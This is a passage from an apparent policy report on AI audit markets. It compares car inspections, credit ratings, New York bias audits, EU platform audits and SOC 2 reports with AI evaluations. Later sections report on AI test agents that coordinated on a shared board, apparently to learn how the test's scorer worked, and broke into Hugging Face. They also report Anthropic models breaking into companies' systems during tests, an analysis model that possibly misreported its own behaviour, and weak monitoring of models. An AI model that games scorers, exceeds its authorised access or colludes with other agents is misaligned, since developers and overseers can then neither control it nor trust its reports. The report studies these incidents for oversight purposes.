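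The study covered 28 million tests at 11,423 garages between 2007 and 2010. It estimated how a garage's pass rate changed with each extra rival within 0.2 miles, roughly two city blocks, allowing for the neighbourhood and for each car's make, model, age and mileage. One more rival raised the pass rate by about 0.09 percentage points. Since 93% of cars passed, that is about one in every 80 cars that would otherwise have failed.

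Garages in busy areas might have higher pass rates for innocent reasons, such as learning repair techniques from one another. Bennett and colleagues therefore looked for differences that only competition for customers would explain.

| Tests compared | Change in pass rate for each extra nearby rival, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Garages that test only their own organisation's vehicles | No increase |
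| Cars from model year 2000 or earlier, whose tests are easier to manipulate | +0.25 |
| Cars from model year 2001 or later | About zero |
| Garages that have done inspections for more than a year | +0.07 |
| Newer garages | +0.29 |
| Luxury cars, whose owners are less likely to switch garages | About zero |
| Other cars | +0.11 |

Competition affected pass rates only for older cars, on which cheating was easier. A mechanic can erase a car's stored fault codes just before a test, but this also resets some of the car's self-checks. The rules let older cars pass with two incomplete self-checks but newer cars with only one. In a separate study, *Discretion and manipulation by experts*, Pierce and Snyder found that when the state tightened its emissions limits, more than half of the vehicles newly at risk of failing passed immediately.

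### The first rival matters most

Barahona, Montero and Skorin (2026) argue in *Competition and Misconduct in Certification Markets* that the effect in New York was small, at 0.09 percentage points, because garages there already had plenty of competition. They studied Chile, where the government decides how many firms may inspect cars in each local market. About half of the markets outside Santiago, the capital, had only one firm. Chilean inspection stations may not do repairs or advertise, so they have little to offer drivers except a convenient location and a pass.

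Between 2015 and 2024 the government let extra firms into 13 of these markets. Barahona and colleagues studied cars at least ten years old, comparing emissions test results for the same car at the same station before and after a new firm arrived. About 90% of cars passed before entry. Entry raised the pass rate by five percentage points, which cut rejections in half. The increase began about six months before the new station opened, apparently because existing stations were already building a reputation for easy passes.

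Most of the damage came when a monopoly gained its first rival, and further rivals added little. Barahona and colleagues applied the New York method to Santiago, where many firms already competed, and found almost no effect, although the pattern of emissions readings there suggested misconduct. If adding an auditor to a crowded market changes nothing, the auditors may be honest or already as lenient as they dare to be.

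Two stations that share a fixed number of drivers would both earn more if both stayed honest than if both cheated. Suppose they split 1,000 cars at $20 each, and that the risk of losing its licence costs a cheating station an average of $4 per car. If both are honest, each earns $10,000. If one starts passing dirty cars and attracts 700 drivers, it earns $11,200 and its honest rival earns $6,000. If the rival cheats too, each earns $8,000. That is $2,000 less than when both were honest, but a station that returned to honesty alone would earn only $6,000.

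Government inspectors visited Chilean stations about once a week, without warning, and the government could cancel a station's concession. Stations were still lenient, partly because inspectors had trouble seeing whether staff were manipulating a test. Barahona and colleagues would have firms compete for the exclusive right to serve a town, so that drivers would have no more lenient station to go to.

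### When a newcomer was stricter

S&P took the opposite approach when it began rating American insurers in the late 1980s. For decades A.M. Best had been the only agency rating these insurers' ability to pay claims. S&P issued full ratings for 25 property and liability insurers in 1992 and for more than 250 by the end of the decade. Doherty, Kartasheva and Phillips (2012), in *Information Effect of Entry Into Credit Ratings Market*, asked why an insurer that already had a rating would pay for another.

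Their answer is that A.M. Best sorted insurers into broad grades, so a company near the top of a grade looked no safer than one near the bottom. The stronger company would gain from a second rating that showed the difference, which a lenient rating would not do. A newcomer could therefore find customers among the better companies in each grade by setting a higher standard.

Doherty and colleagues estimated each insurer's risk of insolvency from public data and found that S&P demanded more financial strength than A.M. Best for a similar rating. After correcting statistically for insurers' choice of whether to seek a second rating, they found that the companies that bought one were better than average for their A.M. Best grade. A.M. Best responded by disclosing more information. These results show that S&P, the newcomer, raised the standard and helped buyers tell insurers apart, but they don't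 establish that A.M. Best itself became stricter.

Insurers paid both agencies, so the client-pays arrangement cannot by itself explain why competition did harm elsewhere. An important part of the difference is that the insurers' customers cared about the ratings. Companies that buy insurance usually insist on a highly rated insurer, and brokers often refuse to recommend one that A.M. Best rates below A−. S&P's rating was worth buying only if these people could learn something new from it. A driver in New York, by contrast, needs only a certificate that the state will accept, and any licensed garage can issue one. A newcomer can gain by being strict when it has to convince a sceptical reader, but if readers treat all certificates alike, it has more to gain from making them easy to get.

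Competition from an agency that investors pay may also help. Such an agency could not win customers by giving companies generous ratings, and its ratings could expose mistakes by agencies that issuers pay. Becker and Milbourn cite evidence that competition helped among stock analysts, whose income comes indirectly from investors. Analysts also make short-term predictions, so readers learn quickly who was wrong, whereas a rated corporate bond may take ten or twenty years to mature.

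However, readers can also have reasons to prefer favorable ratings. Many insurers must hold more capital against poorly rated investments, so a generous rating can save them money. Gilmore (2025), in *Insurers and private credit*, reports fears that smaller agencies are understating the risk of loans that insurers have bought. Nobody has yet shown how far those ratings are wrong, but the concern fits the incentives, because even an insurer that wants a strict rating of itself may want lenient ratings of its investments. Competition Policy International's *Looking at Credit Rating Agencies Through a Leegin Lens* quotes a warning that ratings quality has "surprisingly few friends", because issuers want high ratings and investors dislike downgrades.

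### How far the comparison fits AI audits

AI evaluators face weaker reputational pressure than the basic ratings model assumes, because in that model a default always exposes a dishonest rating. An AI system with a dangerous flaw may never cause a visible disaster, and even if it does, outsiders may not learn what the evaluator knew. The developer may also have changed the system since the audit, which gives the evaluator a plausible excuse. In the earlier example, with a 5% chance of public failure, hiding a flaw had an expected cost to the evaluator of $450,000. If only one failure in five exposed the evaluator, that cost would fall to $90,000, compared with the $1 million the client is worth.

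Large clients add to the temptation to be lenient. Bolton and colleagues predict that agencies will inflate ratings more for issuers that bring them more business, and cite He, Qian and Strahan (2009), who found more favourable ratings for large issuers of structured products, such as securities built from mortgages. That market was also concentrated. In a sample of subprime mortgage deals that American regulators examined, 12 arrangers accounted for 80% of the business. An evaluator of frontier AI has even fewer developers to choose from.

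For now, the shortage of specialised evaluators limits developers' ability to shop around. The Chilean results suggest that a second credible evaluator in each speciality could matter more than a tenth. But prices were fixed in both inspection markets, which pushed firms to compete through leniency, whereas AI evaluators can also compete on price.

Developers also have more reason than drivers to care about some of the problems an audit could find. Chilean stations became more lenient about vehicle safety as well as emissions, yet Barahona and colleagues found no increase in road accidents. One explanation they offer is that drivers learned about faulty brakes during the inspection and repaired them later or drove more carefully, even when the station passed the car. An AI developer would similarly want to fix a weakness that let thieves steal its model, regardless of what the auditor published.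 A lenient audit could do more harm when a flaw mainly endangers strangers, because the developer has less to lose from it.

A stricter new auditor could succeed in AI auditing if careful developers wanted to distinguish themselves, as the stronger insurers did. If two developers both held a clean AAL-1 report, the more careful one might pay for an AAL-2 audit to show that its practices matched its policies. It would have a commercial reason to do so only if hospitals, insurers or other customers treated the two reports differently. If they asked only whether an audit existed, the developer could save money by choosing the most lenient auditor.

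Independent testers can put some pressure on hired evaluators because they have no client to please. A university laboratory can attack a public chatbot without the developer's approval and publish a failure that a paid evaluator missed. But it cannot test an unreleased model or the company's internal safety practices this way. Bond raters can work from companies' public accounts, but issuers of structured products could prevent an unwanted rating by withholding the necessary data. An AI developer has similar control over anything an ordinary user cannot see.

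## Do compulsory audits find problems or only produce paperwork?

A law that requires companies to buy audits can create customers who want only the certificate, like the drivers who took old cars to New York's garages. It can also force companies that would never have volunteered for an audit to have one and publish bad results.

Three audit markets offer evidence about software and algorithms. New York City requires employers to commission bias audits of hiring tools, the European Union requires yearly audits of the largest online platforms, and business customers insist that software suppliers get security audits. In all three, the audited company chooses and pays its auditor.

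### New York's bias audits

Since July 2023, employers in New York City that use certain automated tools to screen candidates have had to commission an independent bias audit every year and post a summary of the results online. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces this rule, Local Law 144. The auditor must calculate how often the tool selects people of each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two. The auditor then divides each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate to get its impact ratio. For tools that score candidates, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median instead of the selection rate.

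Suppose 400 men and 300 women apply for a job, and the tool selects 200 of the men and 135 of the women. The selection rates are 50% and 45%, so the women's impact ratio is 0.45/0.50, or 0.9. Under a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule, American regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination, so this tool would look acceptable.

Suppose another 100 applicants did not state their sex. The auditor must report how many there were but leaves them out of the calculation. If all 100 were women and the tool rejected them all, it selected 135 of 400 women, and the true ratio is about 0.68. If it selected them all, the true ratio is about 1.18.

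Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, analysed 116 of these bias audits and found that 83% lacked the race or sex of some applicants. Where the audits disclosed how many applicants had missing data, 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8 in the worst case, in which all those applicants belonged to one group. Gerchick and colleagues consider that unlikely. If the applicants with missing data had the same mix of groups as the others, 28% of the ratios could have been below 0.8.

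An employer with too little data from real applicants may use test data, and the city has set no requirements for that data. About 16% of the reports used test data, and in some of those the auditor had produced applicants' scores with a random-number generator. Random scores tend to be about equal for every group, regardless of how the tool treats real people.

Even a perfect calculation would cover only part of the problem, because the required audit leaves out age and disability, for example. According to DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), the law does not require an employer to take any particular action if its audit suggests discrimination, although other laws against discrimination still apply. The city does not approve auditors or require them to have any qualification. They must have no financial interest in the employer or the tool's vendor, and must not have been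 involved in making or using the tool.

### Employers decide whether the law applies

The law covers a tool only if it "substantially assists" or replaces human judgement. The city defines this as relying on the tool's output alone, giving it more weight than any other factor, or using it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers using the same software can therefore reach different answers about whether they need an audit. An employer that says the score is one of several equally important factors may not need an audit, and applicants have no formal way to challenge that claim.

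In the autumn of 2023, 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers for the documents the law requires, as part of the study *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024). They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices telling candidates about the tools. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city, 14 had posted an audit. Most of the employers sampled hire Cornell University graduates, so the rate may differ among other employers.

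These low numbers do not prove that employers were breaking the law, because an employer without a report might not use such a tool, might have decided its tool was exempt, or might be ignoring its obligations. Wright and colleagues call this uncertainty "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that answered their follow-up questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published reports were below 0.8. Employers had a reason to withhold worse results, because publishing them could help someone sue for discrimination. The maximum fine for failing to publish was about $550,000 a year if the city counted one violation a day, and a lawsuit could cost much more. Auditors interviewed for a companion study said that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it.

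Employers do publish some unfavourable results. In Gerchick and colleagues' larger collection, 53% of audits had at least one ratio below 0.8. This is more consistent with the earlier figure than it seems, because a full audit calculates 23 ratios. If each ratio were as likely to be low as in the first study, independently of the others, about 42% of full audits would contain at least one low ratio. Neither study shows how many audits employers left unpublished.

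The companion study, *Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024), drew on interviews with 17 experts and practitioners, many of them auditors. Auditors often struggled to get data, because the law puts obligations on employers while the tools' vendors hold much of the information. One auditor said that anyone acting in bad faith could "very easily pick rows that would give stellar results". Another described a client that had no records of applicants' sex and assumed that half were women, although the city forbids such guesses.

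The interviewees also disagreed about what an auditor was. Some thought auditors should only measure, while others gave clients advice on fixing problems. Two said wider consulting on responsible AI paid better than audits, so the old worry about accountants selling consulting to their audit clients applies here too. Some employers had used another department of their own company as the "independent" auditor.

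The city did little to correct any of this. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, called the city's enforcement of the law "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). DCWP relied on complaints, but 75% of the Comptroller's test calls to the city's hotline about hiring tools never reached the agency. Applicants who do not know that software screened them are also unlikely to complain.

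DCWP reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. When the Comptroller's staff reviewed the same audits, they found at least 17 potential problems. These were not proven violations, but the difference suggests that a more careful reader could have caught many defects without access to the tools.

### The EU's audits of large platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) places much broader duties on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. For example, they must tell people promptly what they have done about a complaint, and assess whether their services endanger children or public debate. Under Article 37, each must hire an independent auditor every year to check its compliance. The auditor recommends remedies for any failings, and the company publishes the audit report and its response.

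Three large accounting firms, EY, Deloitte and KPMG, carried out 17 of the first 19 DSA audits (Albert, 2025, *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*). The first round assessed the services against 178 obligations (Deloitte, *Spotlight on Year 1 DSA Audit Outcomes*). KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) gives the results of the first two rounds.

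| Result | Reports published in 2024 | Reports published in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Services audited | 19 | 23 |
| Services with a negative overall opinion | 84% | 83% |
| Obligations with a positive opinion | 72% | 79% |
| Obligations with a positive opinion and comments | 17% | 15% |
| Obligations with a negative opinion | 11% | 6% |

So these auditors did report failures by the companies that paid them. In 2025, they found the most failures when they checked whether platforms told people promptly about decisions on content they had reported, and how to challenge those decisions. The opinion on that obligation was negative in 43% of the reports. An auditor can check this concrete duty by comparing a sample of complaints with the replies.

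The improvement between the rounds is harder to interpret. The percentages for obligations exclude those on which auditors reached no conclusion, and the second round included four new services. KPMG, which performs some of the audits, also has an interest in their reputation. An overall opinion means little by itself. X, formerly Twitter, received a negative overall opinion in 2025 because of the number of official investigations into it, although its auditor gave no negative opinion on any single obligation.

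### What the platform auditors left out

Holznagel (2025), in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, found that auditors often let the platform define the standard. Meta's contract with EY said that EY would give no opinions on how to interpret the law. The law required Facebook to act on users' appeals in a "timely" way. Facebook defined this as within 72 hours, and EY used that definition. Facebook also defined posting illegal content "frequently" as seven violations in a year, after which it blocks the user for 24 hours. Readers can now judge these definitions, which is a real gain in transparency, but an auditor who adopts the client's definition can confirm only that the client follows its own rules.

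Holznagel also found little sign of ambitious testing. EY reported inspecting "a submission" to check that Facebook confirmed receipt of complaints about illegal content. It did not say whether it had tried different kinds of complaint, device or account. The law also requires large platforms to offer a feed that does not rely on profiling the user. Campaigners had complained that Facebook's version did not stay switched on, but EY's report did not mention this as a problem. An auditor could have checked by choosing the option, closing the app and reopening it the next morning.

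Auditors were most cautious about the algorithms that recommend posts and videos. In its report on YouTube, EY expressed no opinion on the "design, operation, and monitoring of the algorithmic systems". KPMG and Deloitte included similar statements in some of their reports. EY did read YouTube's documentation and code, and confirmed that the main factors used in recommendations matched the public description. This went further than checking that a document exists, but it did not establish what YouTube shows to a 14-year-old who watches videos about dieting.

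Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Checkbox*, trace this approach to financial auditing. Accountants can often learn a lot by checking the controls around a ledger, because a control that works today will usually work tomorrow unless someone changes it. But a recommendation system responds to each user and changes as people use it. Solarova and colleagues therefore propose that auditors create simulated users, such as a child's account, and record what the system shows them. They cite research on TikTok in which accounts that had never posted a comment saw the explanation "You commented on similar videos" on 34% of their videos. An auditor who only confirmed that TikTok provided explanations would have missed that some were false.

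Auditors also applied different standards to the same duty. DSA Observatory's *DSA Audits* compared reports on eight platforms' rules for labelling influencers' advertisements. All eight passed, although the auditors seemed to understand the duty differently and some checked it less rigorously than others. *Beyond Self-Reporting* (Zornetta, 2026) also found significant problems in how auditors of 19 services verified the data that platforms publish about themselves.

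### How X changed its auditor

Some auditors gave no opinion on subjects that European regulators were investigating. Holznagel counts 14 provisions that EY skipped in its Facebook audit, including those on assessing and reducing risks to society. EY reasoned that the European Commission, which enforces the law against large platforms, might hold evidence that EY had not seen. An industry group of audit firms had recommended this approach. Holznagel finds no basis for it in the law, and EY wrote that Facebook had cooperated fully. Albert suspects that the firms feared liability if the Commission later contradicted them.

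FTI Consulting, which audited X in the first round, did not follow that advice. It examined X's handling of risks to society while the Commission was investigating the same matter, and gave negative opinions. It found basic gaps in X's analysis of its recommendation system and advertising. X said it had assessed the risks from its use of data separately, but did not produce it. No other platform received a negative opinion on these duties in that round.

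X declined to carry out FTI's recommendations on these duties, arguing that the Commission might interpret the law differently. It then hired another firm, BDO, which belonged to the industry group and gave no opinion on the matters under investigation. Of the 19 services in the first round, only X and AliExpress changed auditors for the second.

X was free to change auditors, and some other EU rules require companies to do so periodically. Nothing on record proves that X wanted an easier audit. But the number of negative opinions fell between the two rounds partly because no later opinions replaced FTI's negative ones. BDO did not re-examine the disputed duties and find that FTI had been wrong.

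The Commission has more power to act on audit reports than New York's consumer agency. According to KPMG, by January 2026 the Commission had requested information under the Act 58 times and opened 15 investigations. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million for breaking transparency rules. However, it reached that decision through its own investigation. Albert writes that the Commission has not yet said whether auditors may withhold opinions in such cases.

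### Security reports and the accusations against Delve

A SOC 2 report is an accountant's opinion on a company's data controls, and some AI developers buy one. No general law requires software companies to get a report, but many large customers will not sign a contract without one. This might work better than a legal mandate, because the customers' own data is at risk, which gives them a reason to care whether the audit was any good.

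The supplier first describes its system and chooses what the report will cover. Security is compulsory, but privacy, confidentiality and other topics are optional. The supplier also designs its own controls to satisfy criteria set by the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. One control might be to close departing employees' accounts within a day. For a Type 1 report, the auditor judges whether the controls were suitably designed on a particular date. For a Type 2 report, the auditor also tests whether they worked over several months, for example by taking 25 people who left and checking when each account was closed.

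Many suppliers use software to gather evidence for the auditor. Delve, a start-up that had raised $32 million at a $300 million valuation, sold such software. It promised to do in days what normally takes six to twelve months, according to WeMoral's *Delve sold fake compliance then called the whistleblower a hacker*.

In March 2026 an anonymous writer, DeepDelver (2026), alleged in *Delve* that the company invented evidence and wrote auditors' conclusions for firms that signed them without proper checks. IANS Research's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) describes further allegations, including that conclusions were written before the review period ended. Controls allegedly passed even when evidence was missing about who had access to data or how responses to security incidents were tested.

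Delve denies this. Its *Response to Misleading Claims* says that the company automates preparation and does not issue SOC 2 reports, and that independent auditors are responsible for the final opinions. It also says that what its accuser called pre-filled evidence were standard templates.

The accusations and the denial are documented. Captain Compliance's *The Delve Scandal* and WeMoral both report that Delve and the start-up investor Y Combinator parted ways, and WeMoral adds that a class action followed. None of this proves fraud. Oliver, in *SOC 2 as a Service or a Scam*, takes the allegations seriously but says he has not verified them.

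According to WeMoral, 493 of 494 leaked reports were nearly identical, down to the same typing error. Shared wording is weak evidence of fraud, because it could come from an honest template. Identical test results from different companies, or conclusions dated before the tests, would be harder to explain. To determine whether the reports were fraudulent, someone would have to compare them with the auditors' working papers, which is how inspectors exposed BF Borgers.

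Even if Delve's account is correct, customers still depend on the auditor to look beyond the material the software prepared. Clarence Chio, chief executive of Coverbase, writes that customers tend to relax and move on once a supplier hands over a SOC 2 report. A purchasing department may need the report mainly to complete its file. If hundreds of customers accepted inadequate reports, as the allegations imply, they did not read them carefully despite their interest in security.

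### When audits lead to changes

Better standards alone may not prevent checkbox audits. New York prescribed an exact calculation, so auditors could stop once they had done it. The EU set broad duties, and auditors let platforms decide what those duties meant. SOC 2 combines common criteria with controls that each company designs for itself. Brundage and colleagues' warning about rigid and loose standards fits all three markets. Those writing standards for the frontier AI audits that Illinois will require face the same difficulty.

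The audits' intended readers were in a poor position to demand more. Supporters of New York's law expected job applicants to use the audits to make informed choices, but applicants who need work may have little choice. Wright and colleagues' students often failed to find an audit within half an hour, even after clicking through an average of 19 pages, and none of the reports they found explained enough to guide an applicant.

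Nevertheless, some companies changed their behaviour. One employer told Wright and colleagues that it had avoided using automated tools for jobs in New York, though it used them elsewhere. Whether this helped applicants depends on how fairly its recruiters judged them, which no law required anyone to measure. One auditor told Groves and colleagues that the audits had given clients a single document describing their AI system. Another said this helped staff understand that they could have a say in how their company developed and used AI.

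Large platforms also made improvements. KPMG reports that several added contact points for users and support for more languages, often midway through the audited period. In the second round, no auditor gave a negative opinion on compliance with the rules about explaining recommendation systems and offering alternatives. The Commission was investigating platforms at the same time, so the audits may explain only part of the improvement. The audits probably helped most with duties that a company could meet by publishing a clearer notice or fixing a slow procedure, which cost much less than redesigning a profitable algorithm.

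New York's clearest commitments to change came after the Comptroller audited DCWP, which did not choose or pay its auditor. DCWP agreed to route complaints properly, train its staff and, where appropriate, ask employers to demonstrate their hiring tools. If it follows through on the demonstrations, its staff will see what a tool does, which the bias audits never required.

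## How much can a developer choose what is tested and published?

Some New York employers paid for a bias audit and then declined to post it. In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of the argument that people will assume a company hiding a result has a bad one. By that reasoning, withholding the audits should not have helped the employers. If the argument held for AI audits, selective disclosure would do little harm, because readers could infer the bad results that developers left out.

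### Why silence should give a bad result away

Suppose five companies each sell a medical chatbot, and an auditor has given the chatbots safety scores of 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100. A hospital knows the scores but not which chatbot got which. It will pay $1,000 for each point it expects a chatbot to have.

If no company publishes its score, the hospital expects each to have the average, 60, so the companies with 80 and 100 can earn more by publishing. The hospital then knows that a silent company has 20, 40 or 60, so it expects 40, and the company with 60 publishes too. That lowers the expected score of a silent company to 30, so the company with 40 also publishes. Only the company with 20 stays silent, and the hospital can work out its score.

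The argument holds only if the hospital knows that every company has a score, notices when one is missing and suspects the worst. Companies must also be unable to fake a score, publishing a true one must cost them little, and buyers must agree on which results are good.

If the hospital doesn't know which companies have been audited, those with bad scores can pass as unaudited. Suppose five more companies sell chatbots that are just as good on average, but no auditor has examined them. If the companies that scored 20 and 40 say nothing, the hospital sees seven silent companies whose scores would average about 51, so both companies are better off staying silent.

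Outsiders are often in the hospital's position with AI evaluations. Contracts are confidential and some developers don't name their evaluators, so a missing report may mean that nobody did an evaluation. Developers also have legitimate reasons to withhold information. Anthropic says that some of its safety information could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, such as details of how it trains its models. Readers who accept these reasons can't assume that every omission hides a bad result.

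People may also be too trusting when results are withheld. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021), Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin tested the argument in laboratory games. Players who received no report were not suspicious enough, so players with poor results gained by withholding them.

### A certifier that reveals almost nothing

Alessandro Lizzeri found in *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries* (1999) that when a certifier has no competitors and can decide how much to reveal, it makes the most money by revealing almost nothing.

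In the example with five chatbots, suppose the certifier gives the same certificate to every company that pays. The hospital expects a certified chatbot to score 60 and assumes that an uncertified one scores 20. The certificate therefore adds $40,000 to the price of every chatbot, including the worst, and the certifier can charge nearly that much. All five companies pay, so the hospital learns nothing about which chatbots are better. The certifier would earn less than half as much by publishing the scores, because the companies with weaker chatbots would not pay to have theirs published. If some chatbots were too dangerous to buy at any price, the certifier would refuse to certify them, but it would still give all the others the same certificate.

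Lizzeri also showed that competition can lead certifiers to reveal everything. A second certifier can attract the better companies by offering, for a lower fee, to show how good they are, much as S&P attracted the stronger insurers in each of A.M. Best's grades. This is one of the better arguments for having more than one AI evaluator in each speciality.

In Lizzeri's model, a certifier publishes what it promised to publish, and the company paying for certification cannot stop it. AI developers can often stop evaluators from publishing results. Competition among evaluators informs readers less when developers can choose which results readers see.

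### Choosing the best of several results

In *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity* (2009), Vasiliki Skreta and Laura Veldkamp model companies that collect several ratings and publish only the best. The raters are honest, and their ratings are right on average but contain random errors. Because the company picks the highest rating, the published one tends to be too favourable and misleads investors who don't allow for this. The problem is worse for complex products, because raters disagree more about them and the company has a wider range to choose from. Frontier AI models are complex, and evaluators have no common technical standards that might limit their disagreement.

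Suppose half of all AI systems are unsafe, and that a safe system passes each audit 90% of the time and an unsafe one 30% of the time. If a developer commissions one audit and must publish the result, a pass raises the chance that the system is safe from 50% to 75%.

Now suppose the developer can commission five independent audits in private and publish whichever it likes. An unsafe system passes at least one with probability 1 − 0.7^5, or 83%, and a safe one almost always does. A reader who knows the developer works this way should give a system with a published pass only a 55% chance of being safe. If the reader also learned that the system had failed the other four audits, that chance would drop to about one in 800.

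The calculation assumes that the auditors make independent mistakes. If they all used the same tests, an unsafe system that failed one audit would usually fail the others, and paying for more audits would help the developer less. Five audits of a frontier model would also take a lot of staff time and would be hard to keep secret. A developer could much more easily run one cheap test on many versions of a model.

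*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh and colleagues, 2025) describes how some companies did this on Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks AI models by asking people to vote for the better of two anonymous answers. The site let a few companies test several versions privately and publish only the score of the one they preferred. Meta, Google and Amazon benefited most, and Meta tested 27 versions privately before releasing Llama 4. In simulations, testing ten versions raised the best score by about 100 points. A model that leads another by 100 points wins about 64% of the votes between them.

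A company that tries ten versions and releases the best may have a better model, but its score can also benefit from chance. Singh and colleagues also entered identical and nearly identical versions on the real Chatbot Arena site and found that choosing among their scores still gave an advantage. The ranking favoured companies that had more attempts, even though the voters had no reason to favour anyone. Chatbot Arena measures which answers people like, but more attempts could give developers the same advantage on any safety test whose results vary by chance.

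### Deciding what an evaluator sees

A developer can influence an evaluation before it produces any results. The developer chooses the evaluator, as X did when it replaced FTI with BDO. It also decides which version of the model to provide, when testing starts and how much the evaluator can see.

METR (2026) published a preliminary evaluation of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 in June. METR could send the model tasks and read its answers, and it had a small amount of extra information from Anthropic. It used 38 of its hardest software tasks to try to find an upper limit on the model's abilities quickly, but the tasks were not hard enough to establish one. METR still judged, partly from what it knew about earlier models, that the model probably could not automate research projects lasting several weeks.

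A developer's system card could easily mislead readers by truthfully reporting that METR thought the model unlikely to automate long research projects, while omitting that METR's tasks had failed to find the model's limits. In this case, readers can check the developer's account because METR published its own summary, including the caveats, but they cannot do so when only the developer may publish the results.

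Developers can also leave out important records by mistake. In July 2026, after searching about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had broken into real companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this search missed some relevant transcripts, including some that contained a fourth incident. Staff discovered the omission in August while gathering records for METR. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as serious.

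### The inquiry into OpenAI's agents

In July 2026, AI agents taking a hacking test at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports on an outside inquiry for which two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI's offices.

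METR took no fee, but it used about $400,000 of free OpenAI credits to have GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, analyse the records. That sum could pay for an entire AAL-1 audit, by Brundage and colleagues' estimates. The credits were less tempting than a fee would have been, because METR needed them only for this work. But they made the inquiry dependent on OpenAI, which also limited how fast the investigators could process the records and raised the limit tenfold at their request.

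The investigators established the basic facts fairly well. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated communicated on a shared message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed to be mainly trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked.

METR was able to check whether its records were complete. OpenAI first provided about 285 transcripts, which it had found by searching for signs of the break-in. Such a sample could make attacking look more common among the agents than it was. After METR noted gaps in its evidence, OpenAI invited the team back and supplied nearly 1,200 transcripts of agents that had used the message board. METR then picked 100 messages at random and looked for the transcripts of the agents that had written them. It concluded that it had transcripts from the agents behind well over 95% of the board's relevant activity, although many transcripts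 were missing small pieces.

METR's account of the agents' reasoning is less certain, because the investigators could not read most of the transcripts themselves. GPT-5.6 Sol produced more than a thousand pages of analysis and made mistakes, such as leaving a large amount of data out of a draft chart. It also tended to accept the agents' own view of what they were doing. In one case it did not make clear that an agent had acted maliciously and deceptively.

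About 5% of the agents in the attack ran on GPT-5.6 Sol itself, and METR could not rule out that the model had lied in its analysis. TNW's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) points out that "the tool, the subject and the funder were the same company". TNW reports that Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, called the work a "slop-vestigation" because it relied so heavily on AI. Without AI, the team could not have covered so much material in six days. Another company's model might have caught some of the errors, but OpenAI would have had to let it read confidential records.

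The inquiry could not show whether something similar was likely to happen again. OpenAI and METR had agreed on seven questions, mostly about what the agents did and why. The questions excluded how training had produced this behaviour, whether it was part of a wider pattern, whether OpenAI's safeguards worked and whether its planned fixes were adequate. OpenAI also set the dates the inquiry covered. These left out related behaviour since May and a further compromise of OpenAI's own systems after 13 July, both of which it had publicly described.

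According to The Decoder, METR called for outside researchers to examine the root causes of serious incidents, which it said could take weeks or months. This investigation was narrower, but it gave the public basic facts sooner, as METR said such inquiries could.

METR worried that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders to investigate future incidents, and it wrote that this affected judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction. It stands by its main conclusions. Bauer-Kahan had described the same pressure second-hand, and METR's report confirms that an evaluator can feel it even when it has taken no fee.

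### The reviews of Anthropic's risk report

In August 2026 Anthropic argued in its *Risk Report* (2026) that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing goals nobody intended. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". They could judge whether Anthropic's conclusions followed from the evidence it presented, but they could not check that the evidence was accurate or that Anthropic had included everything relevant.

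METR's best guess was that the risk had indeed been low in July, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. It gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the report's methods would detect a higher level of risk. A summary saying only that METR agreed with Anthropic would have been accurate but would have left out most of what readers needed to know.

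The internal version contained examples that Anthropic left out of the public one. After reading them, Jurkovic and colleagues thought Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Their conclusion is more believable because METR had little to gain from annoying Anthropic. But outsiders cannot see the examples, so they cannot judge whether the reviewers interpreted them correctly or how serious the weaknesses were.

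METR had much wider access when it examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that the public and private versions of Anthropic's report also expressed different levels of confidence about the speed-up. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two, which it thought more likely to be too high than too low, though it considered a factor above two plausible. METR calculated from one of the private figures that research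 was going 1.97 times as fast. The public statement was consistent with Anthropic's best estimate but gave readers little idea of how close that estimate was to two or how uncertain it was. They learned this only because an outsider had read both versions.

### Who controls the published text

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) appeared on the same day as the November review and relied on the same access. Its terms differed from those of METR's earlier work.

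| METR's work | What METR could examine | What the developer could do to the text | What METR reported about redactions |
|---|---|---|---|
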